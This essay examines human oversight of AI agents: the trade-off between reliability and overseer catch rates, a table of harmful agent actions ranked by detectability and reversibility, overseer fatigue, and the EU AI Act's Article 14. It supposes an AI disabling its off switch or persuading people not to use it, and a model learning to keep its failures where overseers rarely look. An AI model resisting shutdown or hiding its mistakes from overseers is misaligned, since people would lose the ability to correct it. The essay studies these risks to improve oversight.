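A more reliable AI may be safer overall even if its overseer catches a smaller share of its harmful actions. Suppose an older AI does something harmful once in 1,000 actions and its overseer catches 80% of these, so 200 get through per million actions. If a newer AI does something harmful once in 10,000 actions and its overseer catches only 10%, 90 get through. The newer AI is clearly preferable when harms are similar in size and simply add up, as small billing errors do. It is also preferable for disasters if they become rarer along with other harms. It may not be preferable if the disastrous mistakes are the ones that remain, or if people give it far more to do.

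People also notice many mistakes without an overseer, because a service crashes or a customer complains. If people can undo a mistake, finding it late may do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues list several kinds of harm that agents can do, including the first four in this table.

| Harmful action | Will people find out? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files in daily use | Yes, when someone next needs them | Yes, from a backup that the agent can't reach |
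| Making an unauthorised payment | Yes, if someone checks the account | Sometimes |
| Making private data public | Often, but perhaps late | No |
| Secretly sending sensitive data to an outsider | Often not | No |
| Leaving a security weakness in software | Perhaps only after an attack | The weakness, but not the attack |

People can discover the deleted files late without serious harm, provided the backup exists and nobody has based important decisions on the incomplete records. The secret transfer can't be undone, and people have no reason to look for it, so someone has to check actions like this before the AI takes them. Herd proposes telling the AI to check with people before it does anything consequential. This works only if the AI recognises which actions are consequential and people read what it asks them to approve.

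If an AI disables its off switch or persuades people never to use it, they can't correct anything it does afterwards, which makes this irreversible harm especially important for the correctability argument. A commenter on *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* expects some detailed errors to stay hidden until the AI's actions grow in scale and complexity, and warns that correction may be impossible by then. People could fix many other flaws gradually, but the AI's makers would have to make it willing to accept correction before it was capable enough to resist.

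### Does using agents make people worse overseers?

So far, the overseer's detection rate has stayed the same over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it will fall, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can read, so users start approving them out of habit. As users hand over more work, they get less practice at gathering evidence and judging independently, which are skills that checking requires. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire those skills.

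Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for this is indirect. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, but that doesn't show they would miss more errors. Developers' reports that they struggle to stay engaged are more relevant, though people are poor judges of how well they check. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues have in mind, but its doctors were not overseeing the AI at the time.

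Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the AI itself worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions to them. If a tired overseer approves anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will reward that kind of output, which makes the next mistake harder to see. A model might also learn which problems overseers rarely inspect, and choose plans or explanations that keep its failures out of sight. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and suggest testing for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers show signs of fatigue.

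Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The experiments on automation give another reason to doubt that people will adapt, since people seem to adjust mainly after failures they notice, and a reliable agent produces few failures.

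Others expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a person still needs skill and attention to use them, and that no display prevents the fatigue of approving actions all day. Their argument is persuasive for systems that mainly give people more to read, but it applies less to a display that makes an error obvious at a glance, as the side view of air traffic did.

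A third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI becomes better aligned. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that current rules require oversight, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. They add that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which weakens human correction further. But that change would also interrupt the feedback loop they fear, because the mistakes of the AI giving the feedback would shape the model instead of a tired person's approval.

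### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

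These duties don't yet apply. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as employment, education and migration | 2 December 2027 |
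| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

Many AI agents will belong to neither group. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on too few. The duty falls on the provider, but the organisation using the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions, which also cause the bias. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias. Providers might also treat the duty as a requirement to include a warning, which may achieve as little as telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's directives.

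The duty will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one wrong decision can't prove automation bias, and that for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. Planted cases would help with this too, because their correct answers are known.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Requiring separate checks may be the most useful part of the rule, since Skitka's pairs of students, who could leave the checking to each other, did no better than students working alone.

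Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. Other industries have such rules. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

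A minimum standard for detection need not be expensive. In Gan and Gan's model, requiring an organisation to stay able to catch at least half of all errors without its automated checker adds nothing to its costs if the checker is weak or middling, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest checker, the requirement raises costs by about 15%.

European regulators could add such requirements through the technical standards that will explain how to comply with the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and the organisations using their systems accountable. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.
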